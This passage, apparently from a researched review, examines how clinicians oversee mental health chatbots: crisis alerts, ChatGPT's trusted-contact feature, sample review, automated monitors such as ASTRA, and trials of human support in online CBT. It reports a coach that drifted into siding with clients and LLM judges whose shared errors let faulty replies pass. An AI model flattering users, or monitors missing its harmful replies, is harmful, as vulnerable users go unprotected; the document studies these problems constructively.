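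| Direct transfer to a counsellor | The user stays connected while a counsellor joins | The counsellor |
| Call from the service's counsellor, as at Sona | The user answers | The counsellor, before any contact |
| Notice to the treating therapist | The therapist reads it and contacts the client | The therapist |
| Notice to a chosen contact | A friend or relative checks on the user | The friend or relative |
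| Emergency dispatch | Police or a crisis team find the person | The service, the dispatcher and whoever attends |

Some evidence suggests that people rarely follow up when given a helpline number. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. Ajmani and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which helpline notices on search engines and social media persuaded few people to call. But they cite other research showing that helplines reduce immediate risk for people who use them, so the difficulty is getting people to make contact.

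The survey is weaker evidence about people in the greatest danger. Only four respondents described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, and the others may have had less reason to call. Ajmani and colleagues do not report how many respondents saw a helpline number. Even if all 53 did, the true share who call could be as high as 5% or 6% by the rule of three.

Fewer people should drop out with a direct transfer than with a hotline number, because the user does not have to start again with a stranger. But neither the survey nor the Sona study tested direct transfers, and there seem to be no published figures on how often users of AI chatbots accept them. Sona's calls are the nearest equivalent, but they came after the conversation had ended, when the user could choose not to answer.

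Grow Therapy notifies the treating therapist, who may be able to judge whether a remark is out of character. Glasner and colleagues suggest that, when it is safe, involving a user's existing provider may be better than calling emergency services. It is not known how often therapists read such notices in time or what they do next.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do

The large general-purpose chatbots matter here because so many people use them. According to Ajmani and colleagues, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Their paper puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million, so this would be about 1.2 million people a week.

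OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult user name one other adult to be notified if the user may be seriously considering self-harm. The contact must accept the invitation within a week. If software later detects a possible risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message by email, by text or in the app. OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour but has not said how often it meets that target.

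OpenAI does not say that the reviewers speak to the user, so the person who responds will be a friend or relative with no clinical training. OpenAI tells these contacts that they are not expected to act as counsellors or crisis responders.

To protect the user's privacy, the message says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and leaves out what the user wrote. If the man who has been saving up his tablets had named his sister to receive it, she would know to call him but not to ask about the tablets.

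The feature also does nothing for people who have not set it up. NPR (2026) found in September that ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user who was creating an account. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when someone shows signs of suicidal thinking and serious distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert, told NPR that offering the feature to everyone before an emergency would be ideal.

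Anthropic and Google leave it to the user to seek help. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a detection system separate from Claude can display a banner with local helplines and a link to a five-minute safety plan from the non-profit Koko. If the user dismisses the banner, it does not reappear for about two hours. Anthropic does not send conversations to the helplines or to Koko. Its written protocol for suicide risk includes no step for staff to contact a user after the software detects a risk, although Anthropic says it has separate procedures for concerns raised in other ways, such as reports from users.

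The banner also appears when users discuss fiction about suicide or ask how to help someone else. These false alarms are much less of a burden than they would be at Sona, because the user can close the banner and carry on, and no counsellor has to make a call. Anthropic says it would rather offer help unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it. In an outside test, Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that rates technology for families, found that Claude displayed crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis, and that testers could call or text 988 directly from the app.

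Google has tried to make contacting a hotline easier. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, describe a "one-touch" panel in its chatbot Gemini, from which a user can call, text or chat with a crisis line. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation, so someone who is not ready to call at first can still do so later. Google is also giving crisis lines $30 million over three years. Jones Bell and Richardson, who both work for Google, do not say how many people use the panel to contact a hotline.

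### The objection to sending people elsewhere

In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that many crisis responses protect the company more than the user. They object to chatbots that answer a suicidal disclosure with a refusal or a standard referral and then stop engaging. They say companies build chatbots this way to limit their legal liability. Someone with nobody else to talk to then loses the only support available. A teenager who has just described his distress for the first time might take the standard reply as a rejection and be less willing to tell anyone again.

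Kaveladze and colleagues suggest that chatbots should work more like "community helpers", the teachers, religious leaders and peers whom suicide prevention programmes train to recognise a crisis and connect people with care. Such a chatbot would ask directly about the danger, keep talking while it suggests where to find help, and work out a realistic next step with the user. It might help the user rehearse a call to a crisis line. They still want the chatbot to explain that trained people are more reliable, and to recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user resists.

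The paper argues for this approach but reports no trial of it. Some of its 14 authors may also have conflicts of interest. Seven work or recently worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and the paper suggests legal protection for developers who follow approved designs. Two others work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention skills.

The survey by Ajmani and colleagues gives the objection some support, although all ten of its authors also co-wrote the later paper. They recruited respondents through the charity Mental Health America and asked them to describe one memorable crisis in writing. About a third had turned to AI because they feared being judged, and about a quarter because they did not want to burden anyone. One respondent was frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The respondent never called one and eventually went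 to sleep.

But 60% of respondents did something constructive after the conversation: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One respondent used the chatbot to get through the night, then phoned their regular therapist in the morning. The researchers also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates, who saw contact with other people as essential and suggested ways for a chatbot to lead up to it, such as asking whether the user had a person or place to go to the next day.

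These accounts show that a chatbot can help someone towards human support, but not how often it does. Nearly 80% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation, perhaps because people with worse experiences were less likely to visit the charity's website and volunteer. The survey could not include anyone who had died, and respondents described the chatbots' replies from memory. Ajmani and colleagues say a gradual conversation may be unsuitable when someone needs immediate help.

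Fear of the response may also stop people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Miers and Yeh's opinion article *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that some people avoid 988 because they fear it will send the police, even though the service treats this as a last resort. Miers and Yeh believe that people speak more freely to chatbots partly because chatbot companies generally do not contact the police. If they are right, a company that started contacting the police might detect fewer people in danger, because more of them would hide their suicidal thoughts.

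Abandonment and deterrence need different remedies. A service can avoid abandoning users by keeping the conversation open until a human takes over. When Grow Therapy's coach pauses, it protects the client from a harmful reply but may leave them alone late at night with a hotline number. The software could instead stop coaching but continue with a limited set of clinician-approved questions and messages.

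Keeping the conversation open does little about deterrence, because the user still knows that an honest answer may bring a phone call.

### The case for a person making contact

A counsellor can also get help for a user who will not seek it. In the acute case, providing only a hotline number would have left the decision to call with a participant who had just declined a safety plan. The counsellor could question the participant, try to reach a relative and ask the county to send someone. A chatbot could ask the same screening questions, but a person would still have to decide whether the answers justified sending the police.

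Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven Sona participants who had triggered an alert, four through the questionnaire and three through a conversation. They were mostly glad that a person had contacted them. "I felt like people were concerned about me, and that made me feel good," said one, who had not expected to act on the thoughts. Another respected the app more after learning that somebody was, in a way, monitoring what users told it. A third participant thought that many people would look for an app that could direct them to an educated person when the software was not enough.

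This counters the claim that users will inevitably resent being contacted, but not the claim that contact deters disclosure. All seven interviewees had responded to a counsellor and then agreed to an hour-long interview that paid $50. Someone who had ignored every call, or answered "not at all" to avoid one, might have given a very different account.

Kaveladze and colleagues want the chatbot to lead people towards human help, and the interviewed users valued that help when it came. The two sides differ mainly over who should initiate contact. For someone who is distressed but willing to talk, there is a good case for letting them choose whom to call and helping them prepare. That approach is much riskier for someone with a suicide plan who has stopped answering, because they could die before they feel ready to call.

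### Agreeing to be contacted

Several interviewees were surprised when a counsellor contacted them, even though Sona had warned them in advance and some remembered the notice. Based on other apps, they had assumed that any response would be automated. One suggested giving the warning its own page at sign-up, separate from the terms of service: "before you click this button, we might call you if we think it's necessary." Another wanted to know how soon to expect the call.

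A clearer warning would make consent more meaningful and might help counsellors reach people. At sign-up, a service could show the number it will call from, so that users recognise it, and ask whether they prefer calls or texts. It should also explain when it might contact a relative or the emergency services without asking again. The notice that Glasner and colleagues describe mentions contact from the clinical team, which is far less intrusive than a police visit. But a more explicit warning could lead more people to hide suicidal thoughts, and nobody has compared wordings.

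OpenAI's feature has stronger consent at each step. The user chooses the contact, the contact has to agree, and either of them can withdraw at any time. Before staff send a notification, the user learns that they may do so. The drawback is coverage, because people who have few friends, or are reluctant to worry them, are probably among the least likely to name a contact. Sona's protocol covered every participant, but more than half of those who triggered an alert never spoke to a counsellor.

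Glasner and colleagues propose a compromise that puts the more specific screening questions in the app. Counsellors would immediately call only people with current suicidal thoughts. Others with a positive result would receive help with a safety plan, and the service would coordinate with their existing provider if they had one. This could reduce unwanted calls and give people less reason to hide passing thoughts of death. It would also depend on people answering honestly in the app about current suicidal thoughts, knowing that "yes" would bring a call. Glasner and colleagues say researchers need to evaluate this approach before any service adopts it.

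## Can clinicians supervise thousands of conversations by reading a few?

Alerts show clinicians only the conversations in which software has recognised a danger. In the rest, a chatbot may be giving poor advice to people who are in no immediate danger. Sample review, in which clinicians read a fraction of conversations afterwards, is meant to find such faults.

Grow Therapy's AI coach held 352,649 conversations with therapy clients over about ten months. Scult and colleagues describe three layers of oversight, the first before launch. Clinical psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide clients through trauma or handle a crisis. They also wrote tests with simulated clients. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that she has been taking more medicine than prescribed. If a new version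 passes the tests, the company gives it to some clients while others keep the old one, and compares the results.

The second layer is the safety model that can pause a conversation. In the third layer, another language model scores every finished conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection. They give priority to conversations in which the safety model intervened, and they read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations than of others. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to check the language model's scores.

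The treating therapist can also read a client's conversations and can switch the coach off for that client or for all of her clients. More than half of the therapists in Grow Therapy's network have at least one client who uses the coach, but Scult and colleagues do not report how often therapists read the conversations.

### What Grow Therapy's reviewers found

Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as in those it had not, so the scores seem to carry some information. But Scult and colleagues do not report the two rates, which could be 4% and 1% or 80% and 20%. They also do not say whether the clinicians knew which conversations were flagged. If the clinicians did know, the flags may have swayed their ratings and inflated the ratio.

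A ratio of four can still leave most of the poor conversations unflagged. If the software flags a fraction *f* of all conversations, and these are four times as likely to be poor as the others, then:

share of poor conversations that the software flags = 4*f* ÷ (1 + 3*f*)

If it flags 10% of conversations, it catches 31% of the poor ones. It would have to flag 20% to catch half. Scult and colleagues say the flags capture a substantial proportion of quality concerns, but whether they do depends on the fraction of conversations flagged, which the paper does not report.

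The most useful finding was that the coach tended to take the client's side in disputes with other people, which would not have triggered an alert. The reviewers traced part of the problem to the coach's memory. Over many turns, the coach accumulated the client's version of events and increasingly mirrored her feelings. The company therefore let the coach see less of the earlier conversation. Scult and colleagues report that its scores for this fault measurably improved, but do not say by how much. A shorter memory might make the coach slower to notice that a client is gradually getting worse, so the company would need to check for that.

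Scult and colleagues do not report how many conversations clinicians read, what share of them were unacceptable or whether clients' mental health improved. They report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and that clients seemed more motivated or readier to act in 64.9%. Software made these judgements, and the study had no comparison group. Side-taking could raise both figures, because a client whose coach has just agreed that she should drop a difficult friend may well sound hopeful and ready to act.

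The authors, who all work for or with Grow Therapy, advise mental health professionals to find out how often people review an AI tool's conversations, but do not say how often this happens with their own tool.

### Why random samples miss rare faults

By the same reasoning as for the 100 Boston chats, if a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* conversations has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including at least one case. If the fault occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including a case.

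| How common the fault is | Expected cases in 352,649 conversations | Chance of at least one in a random sample of 1,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 3,500 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 350 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 35 | 10% | about 30,000 |

Reading 30,000 conversations at five minutes each would take one clinician more than a year of full-time work. She could also miss a fault in a conversation she reads. If she notices 65% of such faults, the chance of finding one in a sample of 1,000 conversations falls from 10% to about 6%.

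Random samples reveal common faults much better than rare ones. If a coach takes the client's side in one conversation in 20, a sample of 100 will contain about five examples, enough for a reviewer to see a pattern. But if a chatbot helps someone plan an overdose in one conversation in 10,000, the same review would probably miss it, even though about 35 of Grow Therapy's clients could have encountered that fault.

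### Letting software choose what clinicians read

Targeted sampling can improve these odds. Suppose the software puts 5% of conversations in a priority pile that contains 80% of the cases of the one-in-10,000 fault. The fault is then 16 times as common in the pile as in conversations overall, and a sample of 1,000 conversations from the pile has about an 80% chance of including at least one case.

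The gain disappears if the software does not detect the fault. If it rates the faulty replies as good, so that only 1% of the cases reach the pile, the chance drops to about 2%, which is lower than if clinicians chose at random.

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) compared an early version of its scoring software with 15 clinicians on 75 ratings of simulated conversations. The software gave the top rating, "best practice", 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. Clinicians chose "actively damaging" in 7% of their ratings, but the software never used that rating, so a service that sent clinicians only the conversations it rated "actively damaging" would have sent them none.

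The developers then revised the test. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement between software and clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. But the four language models tested as scorers found only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians judged to have a high potential for harm. Everyone who wrote the two papers works for Spring Health, the mental healthcare company that developed VERA-MH.

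A scoring model can make the same mistakes as the chatbot it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model acting as judge tends to pass a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. It found the problem was worse when both models came from the same company, which suggests using a scorer from a different company. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company.

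Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors can overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was only about as useful as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. These were general tests of language models, so the overlap may be different in counselling. Still, a chatbot that agrees too readily with users and a scorer that mistakes agreement for empathy could easily make the same mistake, and the random sample is the part of the review most likely to reveal it.

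### A safety monitor tested against human raters

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested ASTRA, a monitor that reads a whole conversation and looks for eight problems. Four concern the user, such as thoughts of self-harm or flirting with the AI, and four concern the AI, such as responding badly to a user who mentions self-harm. ASTRA ran on a version of GPT-5, and clinicians wrote its instructions.

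Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 conversations for the test and made about half of the problems subtle. Two independent raters, one of them a licensed clinician, labeled the problems in each conversation, and a third person settled their disagreements. The researchers measured ASTRA's agreement with the final labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 across the eight problems.

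| Problem | Share of cases ASTRA found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| User has thoughts of self-harm | 100% | 1.00 |
| User has thoughts of harming others | 94% | 0.90 |
| AI responds badly to thoughts of harming others | 93% | 0.92 |
| AI responds badly to thoughts of self-harm | 74% | 0.81 |
| AI is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% | 0.74 |

ASTRA found every user with thoughts of self-harm but missed about a quarter of the AI's bad responses to them. This matters for sample review because reviewers are mostly looking for faults in what the AI writes. ASTRA's 94% accuracy in detecting those bad responses is misleading because most conversations did not contain one.

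False alarms were rare, at 2% or less for each problem. Across all eight problems, ASTRA made at least one error in 22 of the 100 conversations. For the four problems involving self-harm or harm to others, it made an error in nine conversations, missing a problem in seven and raising a false alarm in two.

After the first 50 conversations, the researchers added instructions about harm to children. ASTRA then found 55% of the rude or inappropriate remarks in the second 50, down from 79% in the first. With so few cases, the drop could be chance, but a service that edits its monitor's instructions should retest every category.

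The raters worked from the same written definitions as ASTRA, which probably helped them agree. The conversations were also invented and full of problems, whereas most real conversations are uneventful. Even a 1% false alarm rate would give clinicians about 3,500 more of Grow Therapy's conversations to review. Szoke and colleagues say their findings do not show that ASTRA is ready for use with real patients.

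### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) combined targeted and random review of real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The purpose was to see whether users who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm had received crisis resources. Four of the six authors work for the company, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

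They ran scoring software four times on each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. Two psychologists read every conversation that at least one run flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed. Of these 276 conversations, 45 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had given crisis resources in 42 of those 45 and failed to in the other three, which all concerned self-harm.

The clinicians could not sustain this workload, so for another 10,000 conversations from December, the team required a flag in at least three of the four runs. That left 68 to read. Clinicians confirmed 35, and Ash had given crisis resources in all of them. The stricter rule probably missed few failures, since it would have flagged all three earlier ones. But another service short of clinicians could easily make the same change without checking what it would miss.

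The researchers also had clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without seeing which ones the software had flagged. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The software had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources each time. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 100 conversations in 20,000. If the three failures that the targeted search had already found were the only ones, a random sample of 600 had about a 9% chance of including any of them.

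The random sample is an independent but weak check on the software. With only six cases, the software's true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of this size may miss rare, serious failures. Their audit also covered only users who had agreed to share data for research and did not look for delusions, mania or bad advice.

### When clinicians disagree about what they read

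Clinicians often disagree about what counts as a fault, and the calculations so far don't account for this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies on eight qualities after a 90-minute training session. Their agreement was poor on all eight, and they differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts.

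Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of good practice. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies two out of five for respecting the limits of an AI's role, because she gave high marks only to replies that reminded users they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. If only one of them had reviewed a service's sample, the failure rate would have depended on her standard.

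Training and precise questions seem to help clinicians agree. Clinicians in the first VERA-MH study gave different ratings 57% of the time. Bentley and colleagues report that clinicians disagreed 25% of the time in the later study, which used more training and a detailed 30-item form. But the most common disagreement was still between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with adolescents, also found that clinicians still disagreed after two rounds of training.

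Software can agree with clinicians more closely than clinicians agree with each other. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians and the software rated how concerning chatbots' replies were. An individual clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the software's and 0.41 with another clinician's. This may mean only that the software is close to the average opinion, and an average can hide one clinician's serious objection. A service could have two clinicians independently read part of each sample and discuss any conversations they disagree on before anyone changes the chatbot.

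## Do patients do better with regular human support or with help on request?

Clinicians who sample conversations or answer alerts look for faults and dangers. A person can also help patients recover by keeping them in treatment, even if the software never makes a mistake. For example, a man who stops using an insomnia chatbot in the second week won't benefit from the rest of its advice, however good it is.

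The closest evidence comes from internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, which predates generative AI. Patients work through fixed online lessons, usually one a week, and practise the exercises in between. In guided programmes, a therapist or coach contacts them on a schedule, often with a short weekly message, while in unguided programmes they work alone. Some programmes offer help on request, where a therapist is available but the patient has to write first.

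Weekly guidance is an integrated role, while help on request is a backup role that begins when the patient sends a message. All patients get the same lessons, so nobody has to check them for each patient. If weekly guidance improves results, the reason must be something other than catching the software's errors.

### Why a weekly message might help

In *Supportive Accountability*, Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) proposed that people keep using a programme partly because someone they respect will ask them about it. They found little in clinical research to explain why human support helps, so they drew on studies of workplaces, motivation and communication technology.

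Suppose the man who cannot sleep starts an online insomnia programme, and a coach writes to him every Tuesday. He may fill in his sleep diary on Monday night because he knows she will look at it. Mohr and colleagues expect this to work only if they agree in advance what she will check and why, and if he believes she is competent and wants to help him. They also think she should ask whether he kept the diary, not whether he slept better, because people tend to do worse when held to account for results they cannot directly control. If her messages feel like surveillance, he may do less than he would have done alone.

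Automated reminders also increase use, but human support increases it significantly more, according to Mohr and colleagues. Some people need neither. In the pooled studies of self-guided treatment that Mohr and colleagues cite, about one participant in eight or nine clearly benefited, and they suggest that highly motivated patients need less support. Help on request should therefore suit some patients, but others are likely to drop out, since someone who has lost interest in a programme is unlikely to ask for help.

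If this account is right, a clinician has to be visible to the patient to have the effect. A counsellor who appears only after an alert gives the patient no reason to do this week's exercise, and neither does a reviewer who reads transcripts without the patient's knowledge.

Mohr and colleagues presented each part of the model as a hypothesis to test, and researchers have tested some parts more than others. Kwok, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions*, reviewed 36 studies of digital health programmes with human support. They found that developers applied the model inconsistently and paid little explicit attention to the coach's legitimacy or bond with the patient. Human support may keep people engaged for some other reason, such as clearing up a confusing exercise.

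### Trials of weekly support against help on request

Berger and colleagues (2011), in *Internet-based treatment of social phobia*, randomly assigned 81 people with social anxiety to one of three versions of a ten-week programme. One group had no support, another had weekly emails from a therapist, and the third could ask for emails or phone calls. All three groups improved a great deal, by about 1.5 standard deviations on measures of social anxiety. The groups did not differ significantly in symptoms, dropout or the number of lessons and exercises completed, and their symptoms still did not differ significantly six months later.

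The trial was too small to find a modest difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a simple trial needs roughly:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

With 27 people per group, Berger and colleagues could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.76 standard deviations.

Two larger trials found that patients did less of the programme when they had to ask for help, but their symptoms improved by a similar amount. *Randomized controlled trial of internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* (Hadjistavropoulos, Schneider and colleagues, 2017) studied 180 people who sought treatment for depression or anxiety in routine care. *Scheduled Support Versus Support on Demand in Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Käll, Olsson Lynch and colleagues, 2023) reported on 99 Swedish adults with social anxiety. The researchers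 had collected the data in 2009 but did not publish the results for years.

| | Weekly support | Help on request |
|---|---|---|
| **Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues** | 92 patients | 88 patients |
| Completed the programme | 82.4% | 56.6% |
| Messages each patient sent | 3.96 | 1.70 |
| Messages therapists sent to each patient | 7.29 | 3.62 |
| **Käll and colleagues** | 50 participants | 49 participants |
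| Modules completed, out of nine | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Messages each participant sent | 15.0 | 0.4 |
| Clinician time per participant per week | 14 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Average fall in social anxiety score (0–144 scale) | 21 points | 22 points |

In routine care, about one more patient completed treatment for every four who received weekly rather than optional support. But both groups' average scores fell by at least 47% on a standard anxiety questionnaire and at least 43% on the PHQ-9 for depression, and the groups remained similar three months later. Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues concluded that optional support works for many patients and may cut costs, but that its lower completion rate makes safety monitoring necessary.

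The Swedish participants rarely asked for help. The paper gives the average number of requests as 0.44 in two places and 0.6 in another, and nobody made more than four. Not all 15 messages from people with weekly support were requests, because they had instructions to send their therapist a summary of each module. Over nine weeks, a clinician spent about two hours on each person with weekly support and about five minutes on each person without it.

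Käll and colleagues had expected help on request to produce worse results than weekly support. They estimated that improvement was 0.02 standard deviations greater with help on request. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.37 in favour of weekly support to 0.43 in favour of help on request, so either could have a modest advantage.

By chance, the on-request group also began with social anxiety scores about 11 points higher than the weekly-support group, and people with higher scores tended to improve faster. One would therefore expect the on-request group to improve more, so the equal result may hide some benefit from weekly support.

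Missing answers could also have made help on request look more effective than it was. Only 86% of that group completed all the final questionnaires, compared with 98% of those with weekly support. As a rough check, if nobody who failed to answer had improved, average scores would have fallen by about 19 points with help on request and 20.5 with weekly support. That gap is small on a 144-point scale, so missing answers alone probably do not explain the similar results.

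Käll and colleagues also summarise earlier trials with similar results. For chronic pain, outcomes did not differ significantly between optional and scheduled support. In a small trial on generalised anxiety, on-request support worked as well as scheduled support, but participants rated scheduled support more positively. A study of treatment for loneliness found similar results two years later.

### Why patients who did less improved as much

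Some patients may stop because they feel better. A patient who sleeps well after four of nine lessons has little reason to read the rest, but a trial would still count him as not having completed the programme. Others may do the extra work mainly to satisfy the therapist and learn little from it. Mohr and colleagues warned that rigid targets could lead people to log in without engaging.

But in the Swedish trial, people who completed more modules improved more, though only in the on-request group. Perhaps the therapist's weekly feedback made up for unfinished modules in the other group. People whose symptoms were already easing may also have found it easier to continue. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to complete more modules, so they cannot separate these explanations.

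Regular phone calls may help patients who are at risk of dropping out of internet therapy for depression. Pihlaja, Lahti and colleagues (2020) tested such calls with these patients in Finland in *Scheduled Telephone Support for Internet Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*. A follow-up paper, *Scheduled telephone support in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for depression*, cites that trial as evidence that the calls may improve both adherence and outcomes.

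Similar average results can hide a group of patients who need regular contact. Two of the three trials that compared weekly support with help on request involved people with social anxiety, who may like working alone and dislike asking for help because they fear others' judgement. But loss of motivation is part of depression, so a service that waits for patients to write may lose those who most need encouragement.

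Hadjistavropoulos, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Preference trial of internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, let 401 patients choose between weekly and optional support, and 78% chose weekly. The 22% who chose optional support began with milder anxiety and panic. Both groups improved by similar large amounts, but patients were not randomly assigned, so the trial doesn't show how either group would have done with the other kind of support. It does suggest that most patients offered the choice would not take the cheaper option.

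### The people behind "help on request"

Patients who receive help on request still have some human oversight, which a chatbot user may not. In the Swedish trial, every participant had completed a diagnostic interview by phone, and the researchers had excluded people with psychotic disorders. Clinicians took turns monitoring activity in the on-request group, and staff watched its discussion forum for safety.

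Therapists may also contact patients who have not asked for help. *Examining the Utility of a Sleep Resource* studied an internet therapy course that offers both regular and optional support. Therapists read the weekly symptom questionnaires of patients on optional support and contacted a patient if the answers raised a safety concern, such as a rise of five points or more in an anxiety score. *Examining Change in the Frequency of Adaptive Actions as a Mediator* describes a similar rule, under which therapists contacted patients if their symptoms worsened or their suicide risk increased, whichever kind of support they had chosen.

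This may explain why therapists in the 2017 trial sent patients on optional support more than twice as many messages as those patients sent them. Given that ratio, some of the therapists' messages were probably unprompted. "Optional support" here means that patients can write at any time and a therapist looks at fixed weekly questionnaires, so a chatbot company that offers only a "contact us" button cannot rely on these results.

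In the sleep study, therapists giving weekly support also phoned patients who had not logged in for a week. A backup design could likewise bring in a person when a patient misses a week, as well as when a patient mentions suicide. Software can detect a missed week far more easily than a hint of suicidal thinking.

### Guided and unguided programmes

Reviews generally find that guided programmes work better than unguided ones, and the advantage is clearer for completion than for symptoms. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites a systematic review by Richards and Richardson in which 72% of patients completed programmes with therapist support, 65% with administrative support and 26% with no support. The small gap between therapist and administrative support fits the idea that people carry on because someone expects them to, whether or not that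 person is a therapist. But the figures combine different studies, and the unsupported programmes may have attracted less committed patients.

Trials that compare a programme with and without guidance avoid that problem, and their results are mixed. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services*, a systematic review, found five of them:

- A depression trial found no significant difference between guided and unguided treatment.
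- Gilbody and colleagues found that guidance improved depression at four months but not at 12.
- Christensen and colleagues found that phone or email guidance raised completion without improving anxiety.
- Romero-Sanchiz and colleagues found both versions cost-effective compared with usual care, the self-directed one more so.
- Van Kessel and colleagues found that guidance reduced fatigue more.

Unguided treatment can still be much better than nothing. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* cites an analysis of social anxiety treatments in which unguided digital programmes beat a waiting list by 0.66 standard deviations. In the paper's own randomised trial, students who feared being looked at improved after five weeks of unguided self-help, and the benefit lasted six months. None of them had a diagnosed mental disorder, so the trial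 is limited evidence about patients in a clinic.

### Limbic Care without a therapist

The two most useful studies of generative AI tested the same product, Limbic Care, a British app whose chatbot teaches cognitive behavioural therapy exercises through conversation. In one study, people used the app without a clinician; in the other, they used it within a clinical service. Limbic, the company that makes the app, ran both studies.

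*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested the app with no therapist involved. The researchers recruited 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression through Prolific and randomly assigned 322 to the app and 218 to a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises. If the software detected signs of a crisis, it directed the user to crisis services.

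Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as others opened the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their anxiety and depression improved no more than the workbook group's. McFadyen and colleagues also found no difference in adverse events. However, they had excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, so the trial provides little evidence that the app is safe for those people.

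Users may have spent some of the extra time on the app because an exercise takes longer as a conversation than as a worksheet. Users could also chat freely about their feelings without doing any exercises. Anxiety fell more among those who chose the app's more structured "guided sessions", but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

In the trial, software increased engagement without a human, but symptoms did not improve any faster. This weakens the argument that human support is worthwhile because it increases engagement. A therapist's weekly message might produce better engagement, for instance by getting someone to try the exercise he has been avoiding, but a service would have to measure that directly, because hours in the app are a poor measure of it.

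Even this trial included some human involvement, because the researchers invited participants to complete a survey every week and paid them for taking part. Someone who downloads an app outside a trial has neither inducement and may give up sooner.

### Limbic Care in NHS group therapy

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) studied the app in five services of NHS Talking Therapies, the English programme for anxiety and depression. Clinicians led online group sessions and assigned exercises for patients to do between sessions. Of 244 patients, 150 signed up for the app and 94 used ordinary worksheets.

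Patients who used the app attended more sessions, dropped out less and were more likely to recover. Those who used it more also did better. But patients chose whether to use it, and people motivated enough to install an app for homework are probably also more likely to attend therapy. Habicht and colleagues compared the groups' ages, symptoms, waiting times, routes into treatment and other factors, but these are weak measures of motivation.

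Both groups had the same therapists and sessions, so the study compares an app to worksheets for patients who already have a therapist. It does not measure what the therapist added.

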